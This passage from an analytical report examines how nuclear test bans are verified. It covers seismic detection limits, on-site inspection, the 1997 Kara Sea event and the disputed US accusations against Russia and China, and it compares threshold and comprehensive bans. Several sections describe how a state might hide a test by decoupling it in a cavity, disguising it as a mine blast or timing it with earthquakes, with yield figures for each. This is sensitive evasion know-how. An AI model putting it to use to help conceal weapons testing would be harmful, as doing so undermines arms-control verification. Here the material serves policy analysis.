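| Asia, Europe and North Africa | 3.4 | 90 tons | 220 tons |

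The limits are lower still near places that monitors watch closely. At Novaya Zemlya, the Russian test site in the Arctic, American and Norwegian seismologists had lowered the limit to between 5 and 15 tons.

The CTBTO makes a more modest claim. On 6 February 2026 it said that its network could detect nuclear tests of about 500 tons or more, and had detected all six North Korean tests (CTBTO 2026). Eleven days later it gave the same figure for identifying events "consistent with nuclear test explosions". The figure is close to the National Research Council's worldwide limit for rock that transmits waves poorly, so it is cautious for most of Asia and Europe, where the rock transmits them better. Robert Floyd, who heads the CTBTO, told reporters in April that it is "way less confident" below 500 tons, according to the Kurdish broadcaster Rudaw.

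Floyd also said his staff had found two seismic events in northern Iran in late 2024 to be entirely consistent with earthquakes, after social media users claimed they were secret nuclear tests. His staff could not determine the cause of two much smaller events in western China in June 2020, one of which the United States calls a nuclear test. JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026), a paper from a Japanese research institute, reports a Norwegian estimate of 3 to 15 tons for the two events in China.

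The National Research Council warned that more sensitive instruments, by lowering the detection limit, could increase the number of events that nobody can identify. The CTBTO supplies data and technical advice, but the treaty leaves governments to judge whether an event was a nuclear test. The United States has a better monitoring system of its own, but much of it is secret, so American officials are limited in how far they can use its results to persuade others.

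### Muffling and masking

A state can try to weaken the seismic waves from a test by setting off the explosion in a large underground cavity, a method called decoupling. An explosion in close contact with rock crushes and cracks it, which sends out strong waves. In a big enough cavity, the blast spreads over a much larger area of wall, and the pressure stays low enough for the rock to spring back undamaged. Making the cavity larger than this doesn't weaken the waves further.

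The largest recorded reduction in an explosion's seismic waves is a factor of about 70, less than early calculations had suggested. It came from Sterling, a 1966 American nuclear test in a salt deposit, which had a yield of 380 tons but produced waves like those of an ordinary 5.4-ton explosion. Earthquakes become ten times as common with each unit decrease in magnitude, so monitors must also distinguish an explosion muffled this well from about 70 times as many natural events.

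Other evidence suggests that a factor of 70 is close to the best case. A larger Soviet test in 1976 reduced the signal by a factor of only 10 to 20. Nobody has tried the method with a nuclear device in hard rock, where the National Research Council assumed a factor of 20 to 40 based on small chemical explosions. Decoupling is also less effective at high frequencies, where the Office of Technology Assessment thought it would reduce the signal by a factor of only 7 to 10. Nearby stations record those frequencies, so a decoupled test is harder to hide from them than from distant stations.

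Experts agree that decoupling cannot hide a test above 10 kt, but they disagree about smaller ones. The National Research Council said that a test of nearly 3 kt in a salt cavity might in theory have only a 10 percent chance of detection by distant IMS stations, but it warned against treating this as a practical possibility. The 1966 and 1976 tests both used cavities created by much larger nuclear explosions, so they do not show that a state could secretly make a suitable cavity by other means. A tester could not be sure in advance how much the cavity would weaken the signal. Radioactive gas is also more likely to escape from a decoupled explosion, because the blast heats the surrounding rock less. The Council concluded that evasion became less and less credible as yields rose above about 1 kt.

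The same study gives "a few kilotons worldwide" and "a few hundred tons at well-monitored locations" as the yields below which a state might credibly hide a test by decoupling it or disguising it as a mine blast. The monitoring network can detect much smaller tests if nobody takes such measures. The Heritage Foundation's *International Monitoring System as a Nuclear Test Verification Tool*, which is critical of the treaty, quotes these figures as the yields below which the IMS cannot detect a test.

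Part of the disagreement is about what to assume. In *Proving the Negative*, an essay on the politics of verification, Daley (2026) writes that opponents of a total ban could choose the assumptions most favourable to a cheater and treat any remaining possibility of cheating as a reason to reject the ban, while supporters could stress how difficult the deception would be and what a state would lose if it were caught. Few measurements existed to show which side was right.

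On 30 September 2026, the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada. NNSA (2026) described the experiment as a way to improve the detection of low-yield nuclear explosions. According to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026), it took place in a tunnel and imitated a decoupled test, the method Washington says China used in 2020. China denies carrying out a test. The experimenters added radioactive tracers, which can show how gas escapes from the cavity and through the rock.

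Scientists at several American laboratories had already begun a series of such experiments in the same tunnel. Los Alamos National Laboratory describes one in October 2023 that used 16.3 metric tons of explosive, and says the team planned two more for 2026 and 2027. The series compares explosions in close contact with the rock to partly and fully decoupled ones. The results should help analysts recognise a muffled signal, but they will not apply exactly to nuclear tests, because a nuclear device releases its energy from a far smaller space than chemical explosives do.

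A tester could also try to disguise a nuclear explosion as a mine blast. To be convincing, the nuclear explosion would have to be less than a tenth as powerful as the mine blast, which makes the method impractical above roughly 10 to 50 tons. Seismologists also know mining regions well, because regular blasts give them plenty of recordings.

Earthquakes may hide underground explosions better than experts used to think. The Office of Technology Assessment had dismissed this method for explosions above 5 to 10 kt, partly because a tester cannot count on a large earthquake nearby at the right moment. The Seismological Society of America's *Could Seismic Signals from Earthquakes Mask the Signals of an Underground Explosion?* (2025) describes work by Joshua Carmichael and colleagues at Los Alamos on much smaller explosions. They scaled down recordings of explosions in Nevada and inserted them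 into recordings of earthquakes. Their detector normally found 97 percent of 1.7-ton explosions, but only 37 percent when an earthquake struck within 100 seconds of the explosion and about 250 km away.

A test that small is far below the CTBTO's 500 tons, and an earthquake would not hide any radioactive gas. Carmichael's result matters more for the published detection limits, which may be too optimistic where small earthquakes are common. New instruments have shown that they are common around North Korea's test site.

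### On-site inspection

Inspectors on the ground can look for evidence that seismometers cannot provide. In the failed talks of 1963, Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Kennedy demanded seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government would accept, and, as Daley points out, neither came from a seismologist. Every inspection would also have given the inspectors a chance to spy.

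The 1996 treaty sets no annual quota on inspections. Any party may request one based on IMS data or information from its own monitoring. At least 30 of the 51 members of the CTBTO's Executive Council must approve the request. Inspectors may then search up to 1,000 square kilometres, the area of a circle with a radius of about 18 km, for up to 60 days, which can be extended by 70.

Inspectors would fly over the area, look for disturbed ground, listen for aftershocks and sample the air and soil for radioactive gas. They would need separate permission from the treaty's Executive Council to drill into a suspected explosion site. The inspected state may restrict access to up to 50 square kilometres in total, in zones of at most 4 square kilometres each. The National Research Council thought that restricting access might hurt a cheating state, since the zones would suggest where to look.

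Inspectors would need to arrive fairly soon. They could probably still find radioactive gas up to about 150 days after a 1 kt test. The committee judged that an unhindered inspection would very likely find evidence of a test above about 100 tons, if monitors had located it precisely enough. Inspectors would be unlikely to find evidence of much smaller tests, so inspections would not make a ban verifiable down to zero yield.

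Some experts doubt that 30 governments would ever vote for an inspection, but the 2002 study argued that the mere possibility of one would discourage cheating and give an innocent state a way to clear its name. Neither benefit is available yet. Until the treaty enters into force, only the monitoring system, one of its four verification tools, operates as planned. Inspections, formal consultations and confidence-building measures have to wait. Floyd (2026), in *Statement from Dr. Robert Floyd*, told the Conference on Disarmament that the negotiators included these other tools precisely to deal with disputes below the limits of the monitoring system.

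The CTBTO can still practise inspections. For the exercise in Namibia in November 2026, experts devised a scenario and planted physical evidence, without using any nuclear material. One team played the inspectors, others the state under inspection, and a further group the governments that had requested the inspection. Floyd told Kommersant that Russian experts took part. A similar exercise at Semipalatinsk in 2008 showed that inspectors needed better methods for sampling gas and surveying deep underground. These exercises can improve equipment and procedures, but they cannot show whether the Council would approve a real inspection or whether a nuclear power would cooperate with one.

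### What a state could gain from very small tests

Experts on both sides accept that some tests could escape detection, so much of the argument is about whether those tests would matter. The National Research Council mostly thought they would not. It judged that Russia and China could not confidently deploy strategic weapons beyond their test experience without several tests of more than a kiloton each, which monitors would probably detect even if the tester tried to hide them. The same applies to any other state that wanted modern thermonuclear weapons. But a country with enough nuclear material could build a simple fission bomb without testing, so a test ban would not prevent that.

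The committee could not identify any significant advantage to a state from carrying out tests below 1 ton. Leaders of the American weapons laboratories told the committee that hydronuclear experiments were not among their highest priorities. They preferred to spend the money on computer models and experiments that the treaty allows.

Nuclear powers have usually needed several tests to gain confidence in a new weapon, and each additional secret test raises the chance that at least one will be detected. If each test has a 90 percent chance of escaping detection, the chance that three in a row will escape is only 73 percent. To have a 90 percent chance of escaping detection in Asia or Europe, a tester who did not muffle the explosion would have to keep its yield below about 35 tons.

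Part of the case for taking small tests seriously comes from the same study. The Soviet Union carried out about 90 hydronuclear experiments and used them much more in weapons development than the United States did. The committee accepted that further experiments could help Russia maintain or modernise its arsenal. It also thought that tests between 1 and 100 tons, which monitors might miss, could help an experienced nuclear power develop low-yield battlefield weapons. A less experienced state could use small tests to gain confidence in simple weapons that would threaten its neighbours.

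Law in Action's *Can it Be An Earthquake?* describes a more recent concern that low-yield tests would help China refine its weapon designs and study plutonium while it expands its arsenal from about 600 weapons to a projected 1,000 or so by 2030. In 2012, the National Research Council found it unclear how China would use such tests, because China had no apparent experience with hydronuclear experiments.

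A state might also need only one test, to confirm its first design or check the repair of a faulty warhead. In that case, the growing risk of discovery over a long series of tests would not deter it.

American history offers some support for both views. During a testing moratorium between 1958 and 1961, American laboratories carried out 46 hydronuclear experiments, each limited to a nuclear yield of one pound of TNT. President Eisenhower decided that they did not count as weapon tests. The experiments helped solve safety problems in weapons already in production, so very small tests can be useful. But making a warhead less likely to explode by accident does little to threaten other countries.

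There is fairly strong evidence that small tests cannot produce a new class of strategic weapon. The evidence that they are harmless is weaker, because the National Research Council mainly asked whether other countries' secret tests would force the United States to resume its own, and found no case in which they would. A country on Russia's border might care more than the United States about a new Russian battlefield weapon, although the committee thought Russia could probably build one from old designs without testing.

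The Office of Technology Assessment recognised in 1988 that better instruments would never remove the need for this kind of judgement. Some tests will always be too small for monitors to detect with high confidence, so a total ban can never be fully verified. The agency wrote that governments could still consider such a treaty adequately verifiable if its benefits outweighed the significance of any tests that went undetected. Two senators could therefore agree on every detection limit but disagree about the treaty if one thought a secret 50-ton test would change nothing and the other feared it would lead to a new weapon.

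## What happened when states were accused of breaking the zero-yield rule?

Only one accusation has been clearly resolved. In 1997 American officials suspected Russia of a small nuclear test, and within three months a panel of experts found that there had been none. The later American charges against Russia and China are still open, because both governments deny them and the evidence that the United States has published does not prove them. India, Pakistan and North Korea have also tested since 1996, but they announced it, so nobody had to argue about whether they had.

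### The 1997 event in the Kara Sea

On 16 August 1997, seismic stations in northern Europe recorded an event of about magnitude 3.5 near Novaya Zemlya, the Russian test site in the Arctic. American intelligence noticed activity at the site at about the same time. On 28 August, The Washington Times reported that officials suspected a nuclear test. The Russian government said the event was an earthquake.

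The event's location was the strongest evidence in Russia's favor. Seismologists placed it under the Kara Sea, about 130 km from the test site, where Russia could hardly have prepared an underground test in secret. Paul Richards and Won-Young Kim of Columbia University compared its P and S waves with those of earlier nuclear tests at Novaya Zemlya and found that it looked like an earthquake. A smaller event followed in the same area about four hours later and could have been an aftershock.

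In early November the CIA announced that a panel of outside experts had concluded the event was not nuclear and almost certainly had nothing to do with the activity at the test site. The panel could not be certain whether it was an earthquake or some other kind of explosion, but that no longer mattered much. The activity at the site had made the event look suspicious, although Russia was free to carry out subcritical experiments there.

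### The charge against Russia since 2019

The United States accused Russia again in 2019, this time without citing a seismic event. On 29 May Lieutenant General Robert Ashley, head of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, said that Russia "probably is not adhering" to its testing moratorium in line with the zero-yield standard. *U.S. Claims of Illegal Russian Nuclear Testing* (Kimball, 2019) reports that when a journalist asked whether Russia was setting off nuclear explosions or had only equipped its site to do so, Ashley would say only that Russia had the "capability".

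Two weeks later the DIA went further and said the US government had assessed that Russia had carried out tests with a nuclear yield. The State Department repeated this in August 2019. In its 2020 compliance report, quoted in a European Leadership Network analysis from that year, the department made a formal finding that Russia had "conducted nuclear weapons experiments that have created nuclear yield". It made the charge again in April 2025.

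The Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, called the accusation "a crude provocation". His deputy, Sergei Ryabkov, said that Russia was fully complying with the treaty and its own moratorium. But the European Leadership Network points out that he did not say what Russia believed they required.

The United States has published no date, yield or measurement for any of the alleged Russian tests. In its June 2019 statement, the DIA did not say how confident it was or whether other intelligence services agreed. As recently as December 2015, a senior State Department official had told Congress that only North Korea had tested with a nuclear yield this century. By 2019, the government had either learned something new or reinterpreted what it already knew. Kimball suspects that political appointees reinterpreted old intelligence, but he heads an organisation that campaigns for the treaty and has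 not seen the classified evidence.

Experiments like those alleged would leave little evidence for outsiders to find. The Soviet Union carried out some weapons experiments inside steel vessels called Kolbas, which could contain explosions with a total energy of up to 50 kg of TNT. That is one ten-thousandth of the 500 tons that the International Monitoring System can reliably identify. Any proof would probably have to come from spies, intercepted messages or instruments close to the site, and governments seldom publish such material.

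Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, doubted that Russia was using very small tests to create new weapons. He thought any such tests would more likely concern the safety and reliability of existing warheads.

### The charge against China

American officials were slower to accuse China outright. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* that in August 2019 the State Department said China had "probably" carried out several "nuclear weapon-related tests or experiments" the year before, but did not call this a violation. In 2020 the department listed its concerns about Lop Nur, the Chinese test site in Xinjiang, including extensive digging, the use of explosive containment chambers and frequent blocking of data from monitoring stations in China. TWZ, a military news site, later noted that the department's April 2025 report mentioned no Chinese nuclear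 test.

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament that China had carried out nuclear explosive tests, including one on 22 June 2020. He said China had used decoupling to hide its testing and had prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. On 17 February his colleague Christopher Yeaw gave details. The Makanchi station in Kazakhstan, part of the international network, had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75 at 09:18 UTC. Yeaw said this corresponded to a nuclear explosion of about 10 tons, if the device had been in close contact with hard rock.

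The CTBTO issued a statement on each of those days. In the first, Robert Floyd said that the network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test explosion. In the second, he said that it had recorded two very small events, 12 seconds apart, at the time Yeaw had named. The statements are compatible, because the first responded to reports of tests in the hundreds of tons and the signals described in the second were far too weak for the organisation to classify. JIIA finds it unclear why the CTBTO did not mention the events until the second statement.

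The CTBTO's routine bulletin also leaves out many small events. In *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, the seismologist Ivan Kitov (2026) estimates that the bulletin is complete only down to about magnitude 4 for this part of Asia. The bulletin lists only one event in his study area on 22 June, which came 80 minutes after the alleged test and was too large to be mistaken for it.

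### What independent analysts found

NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological foundation, found the 09:18 signal in its own analysis. The P waves were strong compared with the S waves, which is typical of an explosion. But small earthquakes can look the same when only one good station has recorded them. NORSAR concluded that it "cannot confirm or refute" the allegation.

Yeaw was more confident. According to Science's *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* (2026), he said in February that there was "very little possibility" of anything other than an explosion. In Geneva on 23 February, he called it a "probable explosion", based on comparisons with past explosions and earthquakes. He added that it looked like a single blast, which made mining an unlikely cause. Even if he is right, the explosion may not have been nuclear. Christopher Wright, an independent nuclear analyst,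 told Science that a chemical explosion of a few tons could have produced the same shaking.

The location is uncertain too. The CTBTO's published coordinates for the two events are about 59 km apart, and JIIA puts them well over 100 km from the test site. Rombach (2026), in *China's Secret Nuclear Tests*, a paper for a German research institute, places the event beneath the site and interprets the double signal as a nuclear explosion followed by the collapse of the cavern around it. A collapse would have happened in the same place as the explosion, so his interpretation works only if the published positions are wrong by tens of kilometres. Errors that large are plausible with so few recordings, but they would also mean that the seismic data cannot show that the event took place at the test site.

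Kitov searched the network's recordings from 21 to 23 June for weak signals like those from 76 known events in the region. His method found 30 events, 12 of them on 22 June, and most came at times of day that suggested mining. He did not know the time of the alleged test when he wrote, and he did not identify any event as a candidate. An analyst would still have to check his automatic results, but they show that small seismic events near Lop Nur are not unusual.

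Satellite images did not show whether China had conducted a test. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, compared pictures of the site's northern tunnel area from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change. But China could have tested elsewhere at the site, or in a tunnel without leaving visible signs.

Estimates of the yield depend heavily on whether China muffled the explosion. The table shows NORSAR's range of 3 to 15 tons and Yeaw's figure of 10 tons, multiplied by the factors by which experts think a cavity could reduce the signal. The figures for a tunnel come from chemical explosions that Kitov cites.

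| Yield without muffling | In a tunnel (5 to 10 times) | In a hard-rock cavity (20 to 40 times) | In a salt cavity (70 times) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 tons | 15–30 tons | 60–120 tons | 210 tons |
| 10 tons | 50–100 tons | 200–400 tons | 700 tons |
| 15 tons | 75–150 tons | 300–600 tons | 1,050 tons |

The same signal could therefore come from an explosion of 3 tons or one of more than 1,000 tons. The case in the right-hand column is the least likely, since Liang notes that China's past tests at Lop Nur were in granite and other rock. But Rodgers and Bermudez think the area suits decoupling because it includes a salt lake.

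Rombach argues that the explosion was nuclear because its estimated yield of 200 to 400 tons is larger than that of the chemical explosions in legal weapons experiments. This argument is circular, because the estimate assumes that China hid a nuclear test in a cavity. Without that assumption, the signal indicates only about 10 tons.

The strongest evidence may be secret. Christopher Ford (2026), in *US Claims of Secret Nuclear Testing & Implications*, finds the charge "highly credible". He held DiNanno's post during the first Trump administration, when DiNanno reported to him. He argues that seismic data could not have revealed preparations for tests of a particular size, so American officials must have had other intelligence. The State Department also gave Congress a classified annex in 2020, which Ford says contained more than officials could disclose. Ford has long wanted the United States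 to conduct small tests itself, which gives him a reason to believe the charge, but he has also seen evidence that the public has not. Yeaw declined to tell NPR whether the government had intelligence beyond the seismic readings.

### China's answer and the missing evidence

China's foreign ministry called the accusation "completely groundless" and a pretext for the United States to resume testing. China's ambassador in Geneva repeated this on 23 February. Mukhatzhanova and Alvira (2026) note in *Nuclear Testing* that China did not comment on the seismic events.

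China probably has recordings from several nearby stations that could establish the location and depth of both events. Paul Richards, who had worked on the 1997 case, told Science that the China Earthquake Administration runs a large network of seismometers, most of it closed to foreigners. According to The Gazette (2026), American officials say China has also refused to allow foreign seismic stations as close to Lop Nur as the United States allows to its Nevada test site. China's silence is a reason for suspicion, but a government that has broken no rule may still withhold such data, because states keep their test sites secret for many reasons.

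Nobody has announced finding radioactive gas from the alleged test. The United States made its accusation more than five and a half years later, far too late for inspectors to find any. They could still look for an underground cavity by measuring gravity and electrical resistance at the surface. A cavity would support the American account but would not prove that a nuclear device had exploded in it.

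The evidence against China is thinner than in the 1997 case, when seismologists had recordings from several stations and could locate the event far out at sea. It has also failed to persuade many other governments. Before the 2026 conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Mukhatzhanova and Alvira expected the non-aligned states to refuse to criticise China on the basis of American claims.

### Disputes about facts and about the rule

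The dispute with China is almost entirely about facts. If China set off a 10-ton nuclear explosion, it broke the zero-yield rule as all five nuclear powers have publicly described it. China says it did not, and has not claimed that a test of that size would be allowed.

The dispute with Russia may also be about what the rule means. Ashley said in 2019 that Russia "has not affirmed the language of zero-yield". Kimball replies that Russian officials told their parliament in 2000 that the treaty bans hydronuclear experiments. Ryabkov also wrote in a co-authored 2017 article that the treaty bans nuclear explosions "whatever the yield", and Ashley admitted he did not know of it. The DIA countered that Russia and China had weakened a joint statement by the five powers that would have confirmed a uniform understanding of zero.

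The treaty's legal status adds to the confusion. Because it is not in force, signatories are bound only not to defeat its "object and purpose", and the European Leadership Network asks in its analysis whether a few tiny tests would do that. India, Pakistan and North Korea, whose ratifications the treaty needs, all carried out full-scale tests after it opened for signature, yet it could still be brought into force. The moratoria are voluntary, and no agreed document defines what each state has promised to stop. The 2020 finding against Russia was based on the American standard, and the Network questions why Russia would necessarily follow that.

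An agreed definition would remove this part of the dispute, but people outside Novaya Zemlya still could not tell whether Russia was keeping to it.

### The threat to resume testing

According to Mukhatzhanova and Alvira, Russian officials presented the 2023 withdrawal of ratification as a response to the American failure to ratify, rather than to the American charges. The officials also warned that Russia was ready to test if the United States tested first.

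President Trump, by contrast, relied on the charges directly when he ordered American tests "on an equal basis" on 30 October 2025, giving "other countries' testing programs" as his reason. His energy secretary, Chris Wright, soon played the order down, but in February 2026 Yeaw indicated that Trump had meant it. Ford thinks "equal basis" means small tests with a nuclear yield, like those the United States attributes to Russia and China, rather than a return to full-scale explosions. On that reading, the maximum size of American tests would depend on American officials' secret estimates of what other countries are doing.

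Other governments reacted to the order before any test took place. The Russian defence minister, Andrei Belousov, proposed that Russia start preparing for nuclear tests and said it could test at Novaya Zemlya at short notice. At the United Nations that autumn, the United States cast the only vote against the resolution supporting the comprehensive ban.

Rombach reports that, under a presidential directive from the 1990s, the United States would need six to ten months to prepare a basic nuclear test with few instruments, two to three years for a fully instrumented one, and up to five years for a test of a new weapon.

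Many experts think that resumed testing would hurt the United States most. It has carried out 1,054 tests and has the best computer models, while China has carried out only 45 and would have more to learn. The experts interviewed for Defense News in *Experts* (Losey, 2025) agreed that other countries would follow an American return to full-scale testing and use the chance to catch up. Ford makes the opposite case for very small tests, arguing that if Russia and China are already learning from them, the United States is only holding itself back. His argument depends on whether the accusations are true.

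Both charges remained unresolved in the most recent accounts, from autumn 2026. According to the Arms Control Association, Kimball told a meeting at the United Nations on 9 October that no state was openly violating the treaty and that nobody had independently confirmed the American accusations. The United States had not carried out a nuclear explosion since 1992. A month before Kimball spoke, Kommersant had reported that American policy was putting the voluntary moratorium in doubt.

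### Proposed remedies

The most widely supported proposal is for states to visit each other's test sites and monitor each other's subcritical experiments. Russia suggested something similar in 2002, including extra sensors and exchanges of geological data, but expected the United States to ratify the treaty first. The Biden administration later invited observers from the other four nuclear powers to Nevada, but China and Russia declined. In October 2026 the Trump administration was pressing China for reciprocal visits, according to *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026).

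Even if governments agree to visits, a state can choose which tunnels to show and clear them beforehand, and hosts worry about exposing weapon secrets. According to the European Leadership Network's analysis, openness would not compromise national security, but the negotiators never expected an inspection to distinguish a permitted experiment from a very small hydronuclear test in a sealed chamber. Observers would need to be present during the experiment to tell the difference, so visits could reassure governments about future experiments but could not show what happened in June 2020.

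Rodgers and Bermudez also want the five nuclear powers to negotiate a definition of nuclear testing. Kimball considered this unnecessary in 2019 because the five had already said that they shared an understanding. He preferred that they repeat that statement, which would be quicker and would avoid reopening a settled question. But repeating it would not answer the American complaint that Russia and China avoid the exact words.

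Better data would help with events like the one in 2020. Floyd told the Conference on Disarmament that the technology to improve the monitoring system exists, at a cost. Funding is already a problem, since Rombach reports that the American contribution for 2026 was still unpaid. JIIA suggests that China could announce large chemical explosions in advance, a step the treaty's confidence-building measures provide for when blasts exceed 300 tons. This would not have prevented the dispute over the 2020 event, because an ordinary chemical explosion that produced the same signal would have been far below 300 tons.

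Rodgers and Bermudez also suggest that, if the United States insists on testing, the nuclear powers could permit very small tests, perhaps below 500 tons, and monitor them openly. They concede that this would weaken the norm against testing but prefer it to secret and escalating explosions. The proposal would legalise much of what the United States accuses China of doing. According to the National Research Council's assessment, which Liang summarises, tests between 100 tons and 1 kt can help a state improve its weapon designs, so a 500-ton limit would permit tests with military value. Governments would also have to measure yields again to enforce the limit.

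## Which rule made violations clearer?

The total ban made violations clearer for large tests. A 10 kt explosion is easy to recognise, and nobody has to measure its yield to know it breaks the rule. But the ban also led to disputes about tiny explosions, which the threshold treaty had allowed, and nobody can settle them using distant instruments.

It is more useful to compare what accusers had to prove under each rule, and how close they came to proving it, than to count proven violations. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no clear case of a violation under any of the test-ban treaties. India, Pakistan and North Korea tested after 1996, but none of them had signed the comprehensive ban.

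### The two rules compared

| | Threshold ban at 150 kt | Comprehensive ban |
|---|---|---|
| What an accuser must prove | The yield exceeded 150 kt, and the excess was either deliberate or more than slight | A nuclear explosion took place |
| Main source of error | The bias correction for an uncalibrated test site | Weak signals that an earthquake or chemical blast could also produce |
| Yields left in doubt | About 150 to 300 kt | From just above zero to around 1 kt |
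| How accusations ended | Washington softened the charge in 1990 but did not retract it | Experts cleared Russia in 1997; later charges against Russia and China remain open |
| What would resolve them | Calibration explosions and on-site yield measurements | Prompt inspections for larger tests, and observers at the experiment for the smallest |

The range for the threshold ban assumes a factor-of-two uncertainty, and calibration lowers its upper end from 300 kt to about 195 kt. The upper end for the total ban is less definite. The monitoring network can recognise an ordinary test of about 500 tons anywhere, but a tester with a suitable cavity might hide a larger one.

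The range of yields left in doubt is about 1 kt wide under the total ban, compared with 150 kt under the threshold, or 45 kt after calibration. As a ratio, however, the total ban's range is far wider. The threshold's range covers a factor of two, while the zero-yield rule applies to experiments equivalent to a few grams of TNT, and a kiloton is a billion grams.

Kilotons measure military risk better than ratios do, because a 300 kt test can come close to a full trial of a strategic warhead and a test below 1 kt cannot. But ratios show why better instruments will not remove the remaining doubt. If monitors could detect explosions ten times smaller than they can today, they would still miss most of the orders of magnitude between a gram and a kiloton.

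The two rules also produce different false alarms. Under the threshold treaty, a poor bias correction made legal nuclear tests look illegal. Under the total ban, the false alarms come from earthquakes and mine blasts, which are far more numerous than those tests, although analysts can dismiss most of them.

### The argument for a total ban, premise by premise

The claim that a total ban draws a bright line depends on four premises:

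1. Every nuclear explosion is illegal.
2. Monitors can tell nuclear explosions from other events.
3. Governments agree on what counts as a nuclear explosion.
4. Nothing legal looks like a violation.

If all four are true, anyone who observes a nuclear explosion has observed a violation, without having to judge its size or purpose.

The argument mostly works for a 10 kt test. Such a test is 20 times larger than the smallest the monitoring network can reliably recognise. Every government would call it an explosion, and hardly any legal activity resembles it. Even in the 1980s, industrial blasts of 1 to 10 kt happened less than once a year. The weak point is legal, because the treaty is not in force. North Korea never signed it, so its six unmistakable tests broke no promise under it.

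The argument mostly fails for a nuclear experiment that releases as much energy as 10 kg of TNT. The treaty still covers it, at least as the United States reads it, but a distant monitoring station could not identify it.

Governments also avoided defining such experiments for a long time. According to the National Academies, negotiators in the late 1970s left "nuclear weapons test explosion" undefined, although laboratories could carry out useful tests equivalent to a few pounds of explosive. Supporters of a ban suggested either a formal definition set at a very low energy level or an unspoken understanding that tiny laboratory explosions did not count. Either would have put a small threshold inside the total ban. The later American reading depends on whether the chain reaction sustained itself rather than on a number, but outsiders cannot observe that.

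Legal work can look like a violation too. A subcritical experiment may use the same tunnel, staff and equipment as an illegal test. The United States designed the chemical explosion of September 2026, which was legal, to resemble an illegal nuclear test (Trevithick, 2026, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*).

Only some of the premises hold in cases between these extremes. For the alleged Chinese test, governments agree on what the rule forbids, but analysts cannot tell whether the event was a nuclear explosion.

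### The three claims against the record

According to the bright-line hypothesis, a total ban makes cheating harder to hide, calls for less judgement and leaves fewer disputes unresolved. The claim about cheating has the best support. With uncalibrated seismology, a 200 kt test had about a 1 in 5 chance of appearing to be within the 150 kt limit, but under a total ban it could not pass as legal. To escape notice, a cheater has to keep the explosion very small or take elaborate measures to muffle it, which limits what the test can achieve.

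This advantage comes from the size of explosion that monitors can recognise. Preparations are weaker evidence of a violation than the hypothesis suggests, because the nuclear powers kept their test sites and may carry out subcritical experiments there.

The claim about judgement is true for large tests. An accuser under the threshold treaty had to choose a bias correction, then decide whether an excess was slight or accidental. The comprehensive treaty has no "whoops" clause to excuse such excesses, and an accuser does not need to know the yield. But experts still have to interpret ambiguous seismic waves from small events. Intent could also matter if a subcritical experiment became supercritical by mistake, since the treaty does not say how to treat such an accident.

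The claim about unresolved disputes does not fit the record, because two of the three main accusations since 1996 are still unresolved. In September 2026, IPPNW, an international doctors' campaign against nuclear weapons, wrote that all signatory states were complying with the comprehensive ban. The US government says that Russia and China have broken it. A bright line should not allow such different conclusions. But a campaign group's assessment and a government's accusation are both weak evidence of whether a state has complied.

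The total ban can be partly defended because it can greatly reduce the number of explosions that need checking, even if the few suspicious events that remain are harder to explain. By early 1985, during a period of frequent legal testing, the United States and the Soviet Union had sent each other 21 inquiries about tests that seemed too large. Countries have acknowledged fewer than a dozen tests since 1996, and nobody had to ask whether those were nuclear.

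### What else could explain the difference

Both treaties spent years without some of their verification tools. Van der Vink and Paine point out that the parties to the threshold treaty did not exchange calibration data until more than 12 years after the limit took effect. The Soviet Union had stopped testing by the time that treaty's stronger inspection rules came into force. Inspections under the comprehensive ban are still unavailable. There is therefore no record of a serious dispute under either treaty with all its tools in use.

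The missing tools also differ in whether they can settle old cases. Calibration can, because seismologists who learn how the rock at a test site transmits waves can correct their earlier estimates. An inspection mainly helps with one recent event, so ratifying the comprehensive treaty now would do little to resolve the dispute over June 2020.

Inspections might not resolve a future dispute either. According to the National Academies, American officials concluded in the late 1970s that they had exaggerated the value of compulsory inspections, because a state that had tested would probably not let inspectors in. The negotiators settled on inspections by invitation, and refusing one without a convincing explanation would have added to the suspicion. The 1996 treaty makes an approved inspection compulsory, but a guilty state could still refuse and accept the consequences.

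The comprehensive ban is much harder to monitor because it covers the world, while the threshold treaty covered two countries with known test sites. But this explains only part of the difference in outcomes. All three main accusations concerned Russia or China, and the suspicious events or activities were at their known test sites or within a few hundred kilometres of them, in areas monitors were already watching closely.

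The total ban's advantage for large tests does not depend on these differences. In the 1980s, while governments were arguing about whether tests had exceeded 150 kt, stations outside the Soviet Union could already identify a 10 kt explosion with high confidence. With the same instruments, any such test would have been an obvious violation of a total ban. The evidence about unresolved disputes is weaker because there are only a few cases and the missing tools affected them in different ways.

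### The magnitude limit of 1960

The United States had proposed a rule that would have avoided the argument about converting seismic magnitude into yield. On 11 February 1960, President Eisenhower offered to end tests in "all the environments that can now be effectively controlled" (Eisenhower, 1960, *The President's News Conference*). The proposal would have banned underground tests above seismic magnitude 4.75.

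In a January letter to his British counterpart, reproduced in the State Department's *Telegram 5562 to London* (1960), Secretary of State Christian Herter had called the plan a way to "by-pass existing disagreements between US and Soviet scientists". He also hoped that joint research would let the two sides lower the limit over time until they reached a comprehensive ban.

*Memorandum for the Record by Keeny* gives the technical details in a set of papers in which the White House science aide Spurgeon Keeny defended the plan against Defense Department criticism. George Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's science adviser, had attached a draft definition of the limit. Each eligible station would measure the largest swing in the first three cycles of the P wave and correct it for the wave's period, the instrument's magnification and the distance. If at least half the stations got a result above 4.75,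 the event would count as over the limit.

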